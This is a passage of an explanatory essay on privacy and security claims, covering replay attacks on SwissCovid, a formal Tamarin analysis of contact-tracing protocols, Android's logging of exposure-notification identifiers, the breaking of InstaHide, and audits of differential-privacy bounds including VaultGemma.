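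The NCSC did not change its assessment. Its list marks as "acceptable" the risk that Dehaye reported. The NCSC's *Security Issue Submission*, a point-by-point answer to Vaudenay and Vuagnoux published on 17 June, states only that the risk of replay attacks "is known and documented". The two researchers objected in their notes on this answer that the documentation covered only the minutes during which a phone uses an identifier, and left out the further two hours or so in which other phones still accept it.

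*SwissCovid FAQ* (Bossard, Csomor and colleagues, 2020), an independent code review from the same month by employees of the engineering company Zühlke, found no significant vulnerabilities and described the implementation as state-of-the-art. The reviewers wrote that they were not attempting a complete assessment of the code, architecture or protocol, and they could not inspect the closed component that Google and Apple supplied. Their findings are compatible with the reports about replays, because a code review can find places where a program departs from its design, but a replay works even if the program follows the design perfectly.

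At the launch on 25 June, the Federal Office of Public Health (2020) announced that the test had produced 81 reports, 11 of them about program code, and had revealed no critical problems. NCSC's *Current reports* (2026) records that in July engineers fixed a fault, discovered by Dehaye, that had exposed keys too early. Later that month they patched the server because it did not properly verify the signature on upload authorisations. Bossard and colleagues had reviewed the server's code without reporting this fault, though they had warned that more vulnerabilities would probably turn up.

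### False alerts on working apps

That autumn Iovino and colleagues produced false alerts on SwissCovid and on Immuni, the Italian app, and confirmed that the attack also worked on the apps of Germany, Belgium, and England and Wales. The attack required no corrupt official, infected accomplice, or physical access to the victim's phone. It worked because phones get the time from outside sources, which an attacker may be able to falsify, and a phone with the wrong time can accept an expired identifier. The researchers also found that several countries, including Austria and Italy, published some keys while phones would still accept identifiers derived from them, so an attacker there would not need to change the phone's clock.

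The organisations involved disagreed about who was responsible for the problem and how serious it was. Immuni's developers blamed Google and Apple's system and said a change to the protocol should fix it. Google at first doubted that the report was severe enough for a reward, then paid $500. The NCSC again considered the risk acceptable, "especially since an attacker typically must be on site". Italy's data protection authority dismissed replay attacks, saying that an attacker had to take the victim's phone, a claim the experiments contradict.

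### Possible and likely

The researchers and the authorities were often answering different questions. The researchers showed that false alerts were possible, and one demonstration is enough to refute a claim that an architecture prevents them. The NCSC mostly argued that attacks were unlikely, which depends on what an attack would require and what the attacker would gain.

The risk from forwarded identifiers also depends on the epidemic. In *Quantifying the Risk of Wormhole Attacks on Bluetooth Contact Tracing*, Czybik, Arp and Rieck (2022) modelled how phones communicate in the Google-Apple system and found that the incidence and infectivity of the disease affected this risk most, while technical factors had only a minor effect. They concluded that the more infectious delta variant had raised the risk, and proposed countermeasures that existing systems could adopt.

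A forwarded identifier causes a warning only if its owner later reports a diagnosis. When few people are infected, an attacker who forwards the identifiers of random passers-by will usually cause no warnings, though one who collects them near a test centre has better odds.

An assessment of likelihood can therefore go out of date while the software stays the same. The NCSC first accepted the risk in June 2020, when Switzerland had few infections. According to Vaudenay and Vuagnoux's 2022 article, the country had 11,463 cases in September and 100,057 in the second half of October alone. The NCSC may still have been right that the benefits outweighed the risk, but its June argument about false alerts had not mentioned the infection rate.

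A finding that attacks are unlikely can justify deploying an app, but not an architectural guarantee, which is a claim about what an attacker is able to do. The NCSC was fairly careful about this and wrote of accepting "residual risks". The health office said that attacks from abroad were impossible, which needed stronger evidence than it gave.

### How the Tamarin analysis worked

Each demonstration showed one way to cause a false alert, but not how many others remained. Morio and colleagues tried to find them all with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols by mathematical proof.

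An analyst describes a protocol to Tamarin as a set of rules, each of which states what must hold before a step and what holds afterwards. For example, one rule might allow a phone that holds the key k to send a message encrypted under k. Equations describe the cryptography:

sdec(k, senc(k, m)) = m

Here senc encrypts and sdec decrypts, so anyone with k can recover the message m. The model provides no other way to recover m, so it assumes that the cipher is perfect. The attacker can read, block and forge messages on the open network. Tamarin starts from a violation of the desired property and searches backwards for a sequence of steps that could lead to it. If the search finishes, Tamarin has either found an attack or proved that none exists in the model.

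The researchers modelled ROBERT, DP-3T as its designers specified it, and Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which uses the Google-Apple system. The models include phones, servers, health authorities, the procedures for authorising uploads and the exchange of data between countries, and they allow any number of users. The attacker controls where people travel and who tests positive, and can take over any phone, server or health authority. Building the models took twelve person-months, and verifying the ROBERT model took 14 hours of computing.

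They asked when an attacker can feed forged information into the system, and when an attacker can mislead a user into believing that they are at risk. To make the question about users precise, they defined a property called soundness. In simplified notation, for an uncompromised phone A that warns of a contact at time t:

Warning(A, t) ⇒ there is a phone B ≠ A such that Near(A, B, t) and Contagious(B, b, e), with b ≤ t ≤ e and e − b ≤ 14 days

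In words, the health authority must have declared the owner of some other phone contagious for a period of at most 14 days, from b to e. The two phones must have been near each other at time t, within that period.

### "No false alert unless"

None of the three systems satisfies soundness unconditionally. An attacker who controls the health authority, for instance, can help get healthy people's keys published. Analysts usually exclude such attackers in advance, but Morio and colleagues stated each attack in the claim as an exception.

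Let W stand for "a phone gives a warning" and J for "the warning is justified". Tamarin first tries to prove W ⇒ J and returns an attack. The researchers describe the general pattern of that attack, P₁, and ask for a proof of the weaker claim that every warning is justified or the attacker followed P₁. If Tamarin finds a different attack, they add another pattern. They stop when it can prove

W ⇒ J or P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

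Every warning is then justified unless the attacker has done one of the n things on the list. For the Corona-Warn-App, n is 4. Within the model, the app gives no false alert unless an attacker has done one of the following:

- rebroadcast an identifier from an infected person's phone on the same day
- broadcast identifiers made from invented keys and had those keys uploaded illegitimately
- broadcast identifiers made from a real phone's leaked key and had that key uploaded illegitimately
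- taken control of the server that publishes keys and also broadcast identifiers to the victims' phones

Across the three systems, the researchers found 27 patterns: 18 that cause false alerts and nine that allow unauthorised uploads.

| | ROBERT | DP-3T as specified | Corona-Warn-App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns allowing unauthorised uploads | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Patterns causing false alerts | 7 | 7 | 4 |
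| People whom an attacker in control of the server can warn | Any user | Users whose phones were near another phone | Users whose phones were near another phone |
| People whom a group of pranksters can warn if one of them tests positive | Everyone who met anyone in the group | Everyone who met the person who tested positive | Everyone who met the member with the most contacts |
| Time for which a replay can work | A few seconds | The rest of the day | About two hours |

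The number of patterns is a poor measure of safety. ROBERT and DP-3T each have seven that cause false alerts, but the attacks on ROBERT can reach far more people. ROBERT patients upload the identifiers their phones received, so an attacker can silently collect identifiers from a crowd and needs only one patient's phone to report them all. In the decentralised systems, the attacker must transmit to every intended victim, which is harder at a distance and easier to detect.

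The NCSC wrote in 2020 that a centralised app would be less vulnerable to replay attacks. This is true of recordings replayed later, because ROBERT rejects them, but Morio and colleagues found that large-scale relays are much more practical against ROBERT. Centralised systems are better at hiding patients from their contacts, so a government choosing between the designs had to weigh that benefit against a higher risk of mass false alarms.

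DP-3T did best on uploads because its strictest authorisation procedure requires the phone to commit to its keys before the test, so someone who tests positive cannot afterwards upload another person's keys. However, the researchers knew of no country that had deployed this procedure. The result is a reason to adopt the procedure, but gives no assurance about the apps that people used.

If servers in different countries publish the same key at different times, an attacker can use the published key in countries where phones still accept its identifiers. The researchers proved that this class of attack disappears when the servers agree on when each key expires, a measure that the European exchange system adopted. They also found that a patient using ROBERT could trigger warnings for contacts outside the contagious period, and reported this to the developers.

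### Conditions missing from the list

The list of attacks is complete only within the model, so the guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions. One is that every phone has an accurate clock. Iovino and colleagues caused false alerts by violating that assumption, and the Corona-Warn-App was among the apps they tested. Someone who relied on the four conditions above would therefore miss an attack that had already worked on the app. Morio and colleagues state the assumption and acknowledge that their model cannot capture attacks on clocks.

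The model also assumes perfect cryptography, so it excludes forgery, even though ROBERT shortens its authentication codes to 40 bits, which gives an attacker a real chance of forging one. The researchers analysed mainly specifications, and a program can depart from its specification, as SwissCovid's server did through a signature fault.

Soundness also guarantees less than it may seem to, because two phones count as near each other if they are within Bluetooth range, even if their owners were too far apart for infection. In laboratory tests of SwissCovid's settings, cited by Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, the signal passed the app's outer threshold for a relevant contact 89.6% of the time at 1.5 metres and 84.2% at three metres. A warning can therefore be formally sound but medically useless. The proofs do not cover privacy or warnings the system failed to give.

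The model overstates the attacker's abilities in one respect, by letting the attacker decide the outcome of every risk calculation. The proofs therefore still hold if someone alters the power data, the weakness that Vaudenay and Vuagnoux reported in June 2020.

Tamarin establishes which attacks are possible in the model, but the researchers used their own judgement to rank them by realism. They argue that a list of conditions helps with that judgement because an operator can estimate the risk of each item, whereas the risk of "an attack outside the threat model" is hard to estimate. A government can secure its server and control who receives upload codes, but it cannot stop a stranger from forwarding a Bluetooth signal. Signal forwarding is on the list for all three systems.

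## Contact-tracing data found in Android system logs

Morio and colleagues proved their results about specifications, not the programs that phones run. In February 2021, researchers found that Google's contact-tracing program for Android copied the identifiers it sent and received into a log that other companies' software could read, although the protocol did not require this logging.

### The promise about the phone

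In the decentralised design, each phone keeps its own record of encounters. When Google and Apple introduced their system, they promised journalists that the list of a user's contacts "doesn't leave your phone unless you choose to share it", according to The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn't*. In July 2020 Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, described on-device processing under the user's control as "an essential design feature".

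State governments made broader promises than the companies did. In December 2020, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, tweeted that the state's app, CA Notify, was "100% private & secure". The official announcement, *Governor Newsom Announces Statewide Expansion of CA Notify* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2020), described it as "completely private, anonymous and secure". A researcher can test the companies' promise because it covers one kind of data in one place, whereas Newsom's has no limits. His claim was already too strong when he posted it, because DP-3T's designers had conceded months earlier that contacts can sometimes recognise a person who reports a diagnosis.

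### What Android wrote down

The privacy analysis firm AppCensus was testing the Google-Apple system under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security. Its co-founder Joel Reardon had earlier studied SwissCovid with Dehaye. The firm published its findings in *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* on 27 April 2021.

Android keeps a shared system log where the operating system and apps record what they are doing, so that developers can trace faults. Google's exposure notification software logged every rolling identifier the phone broadcast or received. For each one received, it also logged the Bluetooth address of the phone that sent it.

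Since 2012, apps downloaded from Google's store have been unable to read other apps' log entries. But phone manufacturers, network operators and their commercial partners can preinstall apps with permission to read all log entries, usually to collect crash reports. AppCensus found that 54 of the 77 preinstalled apps on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 9 had this permission, as did 89 of the 131 on a Samsung Galaxy A11.

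Reardon did not find any app that had collected the contact-tracing data, but he told The Markup that nothing prevented apps from doing so. He also said Google could not claim the logs never left the device, because it did not know what those apps collected. AppCensus thought manufacturers who gathered logs probably did not realise they might be receiving medical information. The firm found no similar problem on iPhones.

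### What a reader of the log could learn

Google and Apple's claim that nobody can link two identifiers without the daily key assumes an observer outside the phone. An app that reads the log sees the phone's own identifiers listed one after another, so it can link them without any key.

If the phone's owner later tests positive and uploads keys, the app's supplier can learn of the diagnosis by comparing the logged identifiers with the published keys. The supplier may well know who the owner is, since preinstalled apps can have access to an email address or phone number, and Android also logs the name the owner gave the device. Unlike Alice in Vaudenay's scenario, the supplier could recognise patients among all its users without meeting them.

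Sometimes the system log could reveal that a user had tested positive, even without the published keys. In *Log*, Lyons, Gamba, Reardon and colleagues (2023) checked the flaw with a special version of Canada's app that let them report positive tests without alerting anyone. The system log recorded that the user had agreed to share a diagnosis. It also recorded the opening of a consent screen that appeared only after someone had entered a valid code from a health authority.

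A company with many people's logs could also work out who had met whom. If Bob's log contains an identifier that Alice's log lists as her own, their phones were close together when Bob's phone logged it. This works even if neither of them tests positive. The logs could therefore give a private company part of the social graph that the decentralised design was supposed to keep from governments.

The Bluetooth addresses might also reveal locations. Some companies and volunteer projects record where they have observed Bluetooth addresses, and AppCensus described how someone could match such a database with the log. A match would take some luck, because the database would need a sighting from the few minutes in which the phone used that address. AppCensus presented this as a hypothetical and did not carry it out.

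iPhone users were affected because nearby Android phones received their identifiers and logged them. If an iPhone user reported a diagnosis, the published keys would link that person's entries in many strangers' logs, and the addresses might then reveal where they had been. An iPhone user who reported nothing would leave only scattered entries with no evident connection. This mattered in California, where the app had reached roughly 8.5 million Apple devices and only 1 million Android ones, according to a legal complaint described in Law360's *Google Sued Over 'Security Flaw' In COVID-19 Tracing Tool*.

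### From report to fix

On 19 February 2021, Reardon reported the flaw to Google's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who find security faults. He also wrote to Giles Hogben, Android's director of privacy engineering, who replied that only apps with a special permission could read the logs. That was true, but Reardon was worried about the apps that had this permission.

On 12 March the programme told him that the flaw "might not be severe enough to qualify for a reward". Four days later an automated email confirmed that it did not qualify and added that the security team would decide whether to change anything. He told The Markup that he heard nothing more. AppCensus waited more than 60 days before publishing, in line with Google's recommendation to researchers. Its staff had debated whether to publish, partly because they feared people would use the finding to undermine public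 health.

Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, said the company had "immediately started rolling out a fix" when it learned of the issue. Serge Egelman of AppCensus said Google had dismissed the firm's concerns until The Markup asked for comment late in the week before publication. According to a later court order, Google changed its code on 21 April, 5 May and 26 May. These dates fit neither account very well, because the first change came two months after Reardon's report but probably a day or two before The Markup's enquiry.

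The Associated Press's *Dutch government pauses coronavirus app over data leak fears* (2021) also quotes Google's argument that the identifiers "on their own have no practical value to bad actors". This is true of a random number in isolation, but the identifiers appeared in the log with Bluetooth addresses and sometimes the owner's name, and anyone could download the published keys.

The Dutch government tested the fix itself. On 28 April its health minister, Hugo de Jonge, stopped the country's app from sending warnings for 48 hours while officials checked whether the data was secure. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), a written exchange with the Dutch senate, he reported that government experts had reproduced the logging on phones without the update and confirmed that it had stopped on phones with it. They had found no phones still waiting for the update.

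### Diaz v. Google

On the day AppCensus published its findings, Jonathan Diaz and Lewis Bornmann filed a class action against Google in a federal court in California, alleging that it had exposed users' medical and identifying information. In its motion to dismiss, Google (2021) called the theory of harm "entirely hypothetical". It argued that the plaintiffs had alleged only that someone could have used the logs to identify a person and their test result, not that anyone had done so.

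The plaintiffs later alleged that data showing positive diagnoses had reached Google's own servers together with identifying information, according to Courthouse News's *Judge likely to sign off on settlement with Google users*. The parties settled before the court ruled on this allegation.

The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) lists the terms. Google agreed not to reverse its code changes, to confirm in writing that a search had found no exposure notification data on its systems that could reveal anyone's health status, and to update its public privacy explanation. It also said it had found no evidence of misuse and had advised outside companies to delete any sensitive data they had acquired without users' explicit consent. That advice suggests Google could not rule out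 that some of them held such data.

Class members received no money. The judge reasoned that damages would be difficult to prove across millions of users, and that any individual payment would probably be very small because "actual violations are hard to ascertain". At a hearing in October 2022 he signalled that he would approve the settlement, which proposed $1.9 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers and $2,500 for each of the two named plaintiffs. The case therefore did not establish whether anyone had misused the data.

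### Who reads the logs

The contact-tracing flaw prompted Lyons and colleagues to study logging across Android. In March 2022 they recruited volunteers to have their phones' logs searched. The search ran in the volunteers' web browsers, so the researchers never received the logs. Of 1,214 phones, 94% had logged at least one kind of personal or device information, such as a location, an email address or the name of a Wi-Fi network.

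The researchers also examined the code of preinstalled apps with permission to read the log. They found 63 with code to run Android's log-reading command, including nine with code to send the raw log over the internet. This kind of analysis can pick up code that never runs, but the researchers did observe one upload. When they made an app crash and sent an error report through Google's feedback app, the entire system log went to Google, including entries from apps unrelated to the crash.

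The logs contained contact-tracing data, and some preinstalled software was built to upload logs. This doesn't prove that the data left anyone's phone, but it makes Google's word "hypothetical" less reassuring.

Removing Google's log entries may also not have been enough on every phone. In tests between March and June 2021, a Nokia 3.4 logged the full content of Bluetooth broadcasts from nearby devices. Those broadcasts can include rolling identifiers, so the phone would presumably have logged them even if Google's exposure notification software had logged nothing.

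After the researchers disclosed their results, Google changed who could read the log. Lyons and colleagues explain in their conference slides that Android 13 requires the user's permission when an app on the screen requests the full log and denies access to most apps running in the background. CyberInsider's *67% of Android apps log data not mentioned in their privacy policies* describes a study of 1,000 apps, conducted from November 2024 to September 2025, which found that apps still logged sensitive data and that about two-thirds of them did not disclose it accurately.

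### Two verdicts on the state apps

Researchers disagreed about the privacy of US apps built on the Google-Apple system. *Privacy Guarantees of BLE Contact Tracing* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) studied Virginia's COVIDWISE and concluded that the system preserved privacy in typical threat scenarios. One of its authors worked at Google, though the paper presents the views as personal. *A Security & Privacy Analysis of US-based Contact Tracing Apps* (Mitra, 2022) examined 24 apps, including COVIDWISE, and found that every one violated its own privacy policy.

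The two studies addressed different questions. Ahmed and colleagues mostly tested what an outsider could learn from Bluetooth broadcasts. Over three days they collected about 11,000 pairs of addresses and identifiers from two iPhones, and found that the address and identifier always changed together. The attackers they considered ranged from a passer-by to organised criminals who hack a victim's phone, but did not include a company whose app was preinstalled on the phone. They also searched the phones' logs for daily keys and found none. AppCensus had found rolling identifiers rather than daily keys, so the results are compatible.

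Mitra compared the apps' code with their written policies. Some violations look serious, such as nine apps keeping data in storage that other apps could read with the right permission. Others are more technical, such as COVIDWISE's only violation, which came from a software library that uses the phone's location to work out the local time for a dark colour scheme. Mitra did not run the apps or build attacks, and cautions that it is unclear how far anyone could exploit the vulnerabilities.

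An automated tool had flagged all 24 apps for logging sensitive data. Mitra checked these warnings by hand and judged them false, because they were triggered by words such as "key" and "password" in harmless text. Mitra may be right about the apps themselves, but the flaw AppCensus found was in Google's software underneath them. A state that hired an expert to inspect only its own app would probably have missed it.

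### An implementation error

AppCensus stressed that it had found "implementation errors in the system, not an inherent design flaw". Good evidence supports this. The protocol works without the log, Apple's version did not have the problem, and Reardon told The Markup that Google could fix it by deleting one line without affecting how the program worked. A fix like this could not stop Alice from recognising Bob's identifier.

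The error was dangerous because Android has one shared log and let any app with the right permission read all of it. Lyons and colleagues concluded in 2023 that cleaning up thousands of individual log entries was futile, and that the phone's owner should control access instead. Android 13 moved in that direction. The line of code was an implementation error, but the protocol's promise also depended on the design of Android, which Google controlled.

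Whether the guarantee failed depends on where the system boundary is drawn. It held for the protocol alone, but Google and Apple had promised that the record would not leave "your phone", which includes the system log and preinstalled apps. Nobody has shown that a particular user's record left a phone this way, so the promise may have been true for many people. But as architectural guarantees, both that promise and the claim "100% private & secure" failed on Android, because nothing in the phone's structure stopped dozens of apps from sending the record elsewhere.

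The distinction between design and implementation mainly helps users decide what to do next. An update can fix an implementation error, so someone who learned of the flaw in June 2021 could reasonably keep using the app, and a government could reasonably keep the decentralised design. But an update cannot retrieve a log that a company has already collected, and users who installed the app because of Newsom's tweet did not get what he promised, whether the mistake was in the design or the implementation.

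Users could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, so they depended on others to examine the software on their phones. The governor's announcement said a pilot project had "successfully evaluated" CA Notify's privacy, but it did not describe the evaluation. Mitra cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that most states with such apps had not commissioned an outside assessment, and those that had did not publish the results.

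## InstaHide: training AI on disguised images

Suppose several hospitals want to train one model on all their patients' scans, but privacy law stops them from sharing the scans. Cryptographic methods can train a model on encrypted data, but they slow the work by orders of magnitude. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a much faster method, in which each hospital would disguise its images and an ordinary model would learn from the disguised versions. Other researchers broke the method later that year, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

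### How the disguise worked

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. InstaHide rescales them so that some are positive and some negative. Here are two private images with four pixels each:

A = (1.0, −0.5, 0.5, −1.0)
B = (0.5, −1.0, 0.0, 1.0)

1. The software mixes the images in random proportions. With 60% of A and 40% of B, the result is (0.8, −0.7, 0.3, −0.2).
2. It multiplies each number by +1 or −1, chosen at random. If the choices are (−1, +1, −1, −1), the disguised image is (−0.8, −0.7, −0.3, 0.2).
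3. It mixes the labels in the same proportions. If A shows a bird and B an aeroplane, the new label is 60% bird and 40% aeroplane.

The software repeats this with new partners, proportions and signs each time the model passes through the data. In the version that Huang and colleagues considered more secure, each mixture contains two private images and several from a large public collection. They recommended using four to six images in total, a number denoted k.

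The model still learned well from these mixtures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy and InstaHide with k = 6 gave about 90%. Differential privacy, the main alternative with a mathematical guarantee, gave 72%. InstaHide also added less than 5% to the training time.

### The security argument

Huang and colleagues first imagined an attacker who receives every disguised image and a copy of the model at every step of training. This attacker could calculate anything else the participants exchange, so if the disguise is secure against the attacker, the whole training process is secure too.

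They then estimated how hard it would be to undo the disguise. An attacker who tries every combination of public images faces N^(k−2) combinations, where N is the number of public images. With ten million public images, that is 10¹⁴ for k = 4 and 10²⁸ for k = 6. Guessing the sign flips would be even harder.

These figures assume that the attacker tries every combination, which a cleverer attacker may not need to do. To support the estimate, Huang and colleagues related the search to a problem that computer scientists believe is hard. But that argument applies to worst-case images, whose pixels may be any numbers, and they acknowledged that real images are not like that. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, objected that the existence of some images that are hard to recover does not show that ordinary photographs are.

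The sign flips also leave the size of each pixel value visible. In the toy example, anyone can still read 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and Carlini showed that a picture of a cat remains recognisable from the sizes alone.

InstaHide disguises each image many times, so its security also depended on nobody being able to tell which disguised images came from the same original. Huang and colleagues conjectured that matching them was hard. Their evidence was that the disguised images had similar statistics and that their own attacks had largely failed.

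### The challenge and the break

The researchers' *InstaHide Challenge* (2020) invited others to test the method on 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones, each disguised 50 times with k = 6. An attack would succeed if it substantially recovered a significant fraction of the originals.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered all 100 original images in the InstaHide challenge and describe the results as nearly identical to the originals. Two versions of their attack scored 0.79 and 0.90 on the challenge's scale, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack took two hours on a graphics processor and two hours on an ordinary processor, after ten hours of preparation. Carlini estimated that renting the equipment would cost less than $20.

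The team also found an attack that exploited a weak random number generator in the challenge's code. The InstaHide researchers replied, fairly, that this was a bug and not a fundamental fault in the method, but the main attack did not depend on the bug.

The main attack disproved the conjecture about matching disguised images to a common original. Carlini and colleagues also found that mixing in more images (a larger k) made the recovered images better. The InstaHide researchers had expected a larger k to strengthen the scheme, as a longer key strengthens many ciphers against faster computers.

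### The designers' reply

In a revision of their paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledged the "high-fidelity recoveries" and gave reasons why the attack might not work in practice. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of images, so ten times as many images would take about a thousand times as long. They also wrote that the challenge represented an ambitious form of security because it released the disguised images themselves. In federated learning, where participants keep their data and share only updates to the model, an attacker would see only updates calculated from disguised images, a case the published attack did not cover.

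Both points are correct about the published attack. But an attack's running time is a weak basis for a guarantee, because someone may find a faster attack. The argument about federated learning also fits poorly with the original thought experiment, which gave the attacker every disguised image, and it provides no reason to think the training process is secure once the disguise fails. The paper had suggested that participants with little computing power could send their disguised images to a central server, which would then have the same kind of data that the challenge released.

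The revised paper states that InstaHide was not designed to be as strong as established encryption such as RSA. Carlini complained that the designers said this only after InstaHide had been broken.

Later researchers tried to repair the method. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that randomly altering the images during training defeated the attack by Carlini and colleagues, but that a new attack could still recover private images.

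In December 2020, about a month after the first attack became public, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020) still described InstaHide as a method that might let computers learn from data without compromising privacy. Carlini called the award "a grave error". He later added a correction noting that InstaHide's designers had told the prize committee about the attack before the award.

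### A privacy claim without a definition

Carlini's broader criticism was that InstaHide "makes no refutable claims". Its designers called it private without defining what an attacker should be unable to learn. To show that it failed, he and his colleagues had to propose their own definitions, and a defender could always answer that InstaHide satisfied a different definition. The challenge gave critics something specific to attack, but it appeared four months after researchers had begun discussing the paper.

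This criticism goes slightly too far. At least in its revised form, the paper includes the conjecture that an attacker with all the disguised images could neither match nor recover them, and the attack refuted that conjecture. But the paper does not specify how much computing power the attacker has, or how much of an image they must recover for privacy to fail, so people could still dispute whether the attack counted.

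The paper also describes disguised versions of different images as "indistinguishable" because their statistics looked alike. In cryptography the word means that no feasible attacker can do noticeably better than guessing, which is a much stronger claim.

Carlini and colleagues proved that no useful disguise of this general kind can meet the stronger standard. If a model can learn to label disguised images, the disguise must preserve some information about their content. An attacker could train models to classify disguised images in many ways, such as by whether they show an animal or were taken outdoors, and the combined results would help tell one disguised image from another. The proofs do not rule out a method that only prevents attackers from reconstructing images, so designers could still make that weaker promise, provided they defined it. Carlini and colleagues ended by asking designers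 for precise, falsifiable privacy claims.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a precise definition of this kind. It limits how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training method that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

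Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much more likely any result can become when one record changes. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. A second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

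Suppose ε is 0.21 and δ is small enough to ignore. Since e^0.21 is about 1.23, including Bob's scan in the training data can make any result at most about 1.23 times as likely. An attacker might study the finished model and guess whether it was trained on the scan. If the attacker wrongly says yes for 1% of models trained without the scan, they can say yes for at most about 1.23% of models trained with it. An attacker who was 50% sure beforehand that the scan was used could be at most about 55% sure after a yes.

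With ε = 2, the limits in this example rise to 7.4% and 88%. With ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the guarantee would not constrain this attacker. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore promises very little.

To meet the definition, developers usually change how the model learns. At each step, ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example, which is the adjustment that would improve the model's answer on it. Private training caps the size of every gradient, sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. The cap limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what remains. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn.

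The guarantee still holds after any later processing of the model that does not reuse the original data. If developers do reuse it, the privacy losses add up.

### What the definition leaves out

Differential privacy protects people from whoever sees the result, but the company that trains the model may still see all the raw data. InstaHide was supposed to hide images from other participants during training, so the two methods address different problems, as Huang and colleagues themselves pointed out. Developers can also add differential privacy to training on users' phones, where the raw data stays on the device.

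The definition also does not prevent a model from learning general facts that apply to Bob. If thousands of records show that a drug causes a rash, someone who knows that Bob takes the drug can infer that he may have a rash, even if Bob's record was never in the data.

Finally, the guarantee applies to one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. A record might be everything a person has written, one photograph, or a few paragraphs. If Bob appears in several records, the guarantee for him is weaker.

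### A published bound that was false

Outsiders can test a privacy claim that states a value for ε. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined a training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had published their code and claimed ε = 0.21 with δ = 0.00001. Their model recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, far better than earlier methods with comparable privacy.

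Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on a standard set of 60,000 digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. They guessed whether each model had been trained on the extra image, based on how well the model handled it. They guessed yes for 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the others. That is a ratio of about 28, while the claimed ε allowed only about 1.23.

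To make sure that this was not luck, they used a cautious estimate of each rate: at least 4.491% for the correct guesses and at most 0.274% for the false ones. Rearranging the definition gives a minimum value for ε:

ε > ln[(0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274] > 2.79

The true ε was therefore more than ten times the published one. The researchers trained so many models partly to get a striking result. They estimate that 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

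The code mistakenly adjusted twice for the number of images in each training batch, which was 4,096, and this made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, although this makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) still describes a gap between the guarantees developers state and the protection their programs provide.

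An audit like this can refute a bound, but failed guesses would not have confirmed it, because guessing might still have succeeded with a different image or a better method.

### Language models with a stated bound

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. Yangsibo Huang, InstaHide's first author, was a core contributor. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

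Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a private fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". This slightly overstates the protection, because ε = 2 allows one sequence to make an answer more than seven times as likely, though the real effect may be much smaller. They also say that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many sequences. Someone whose address is on a dozen web pages therefore gets much less protection than someone whose address is on one. They write that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

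Repeated text weakens the protection quickly. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Ignoring δ, the limits for seven copies multiply to e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too high to offer much protection. However, most sources supplied each document fewer than three times.

Google tested about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and found none that the model had memorised. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then tested passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with a similar training recipe but no differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues did not have access to Google's training data, so they could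 not confirm where the model had learned each passage. Their result is compatible with VaultGemma's guarantee, which they acknowledge does not cover frequently repeated text, but it would surprise a reader who knew only that Google had found no memorisation.

Privacy also made the model less capable. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and with the older GPT-2.

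| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not given |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as a non-private model from about five years earlier. The loss on TriviaQA is especially large, probably because private training suppresses facts that appear in only a few places. Some of the difference may instead come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe.

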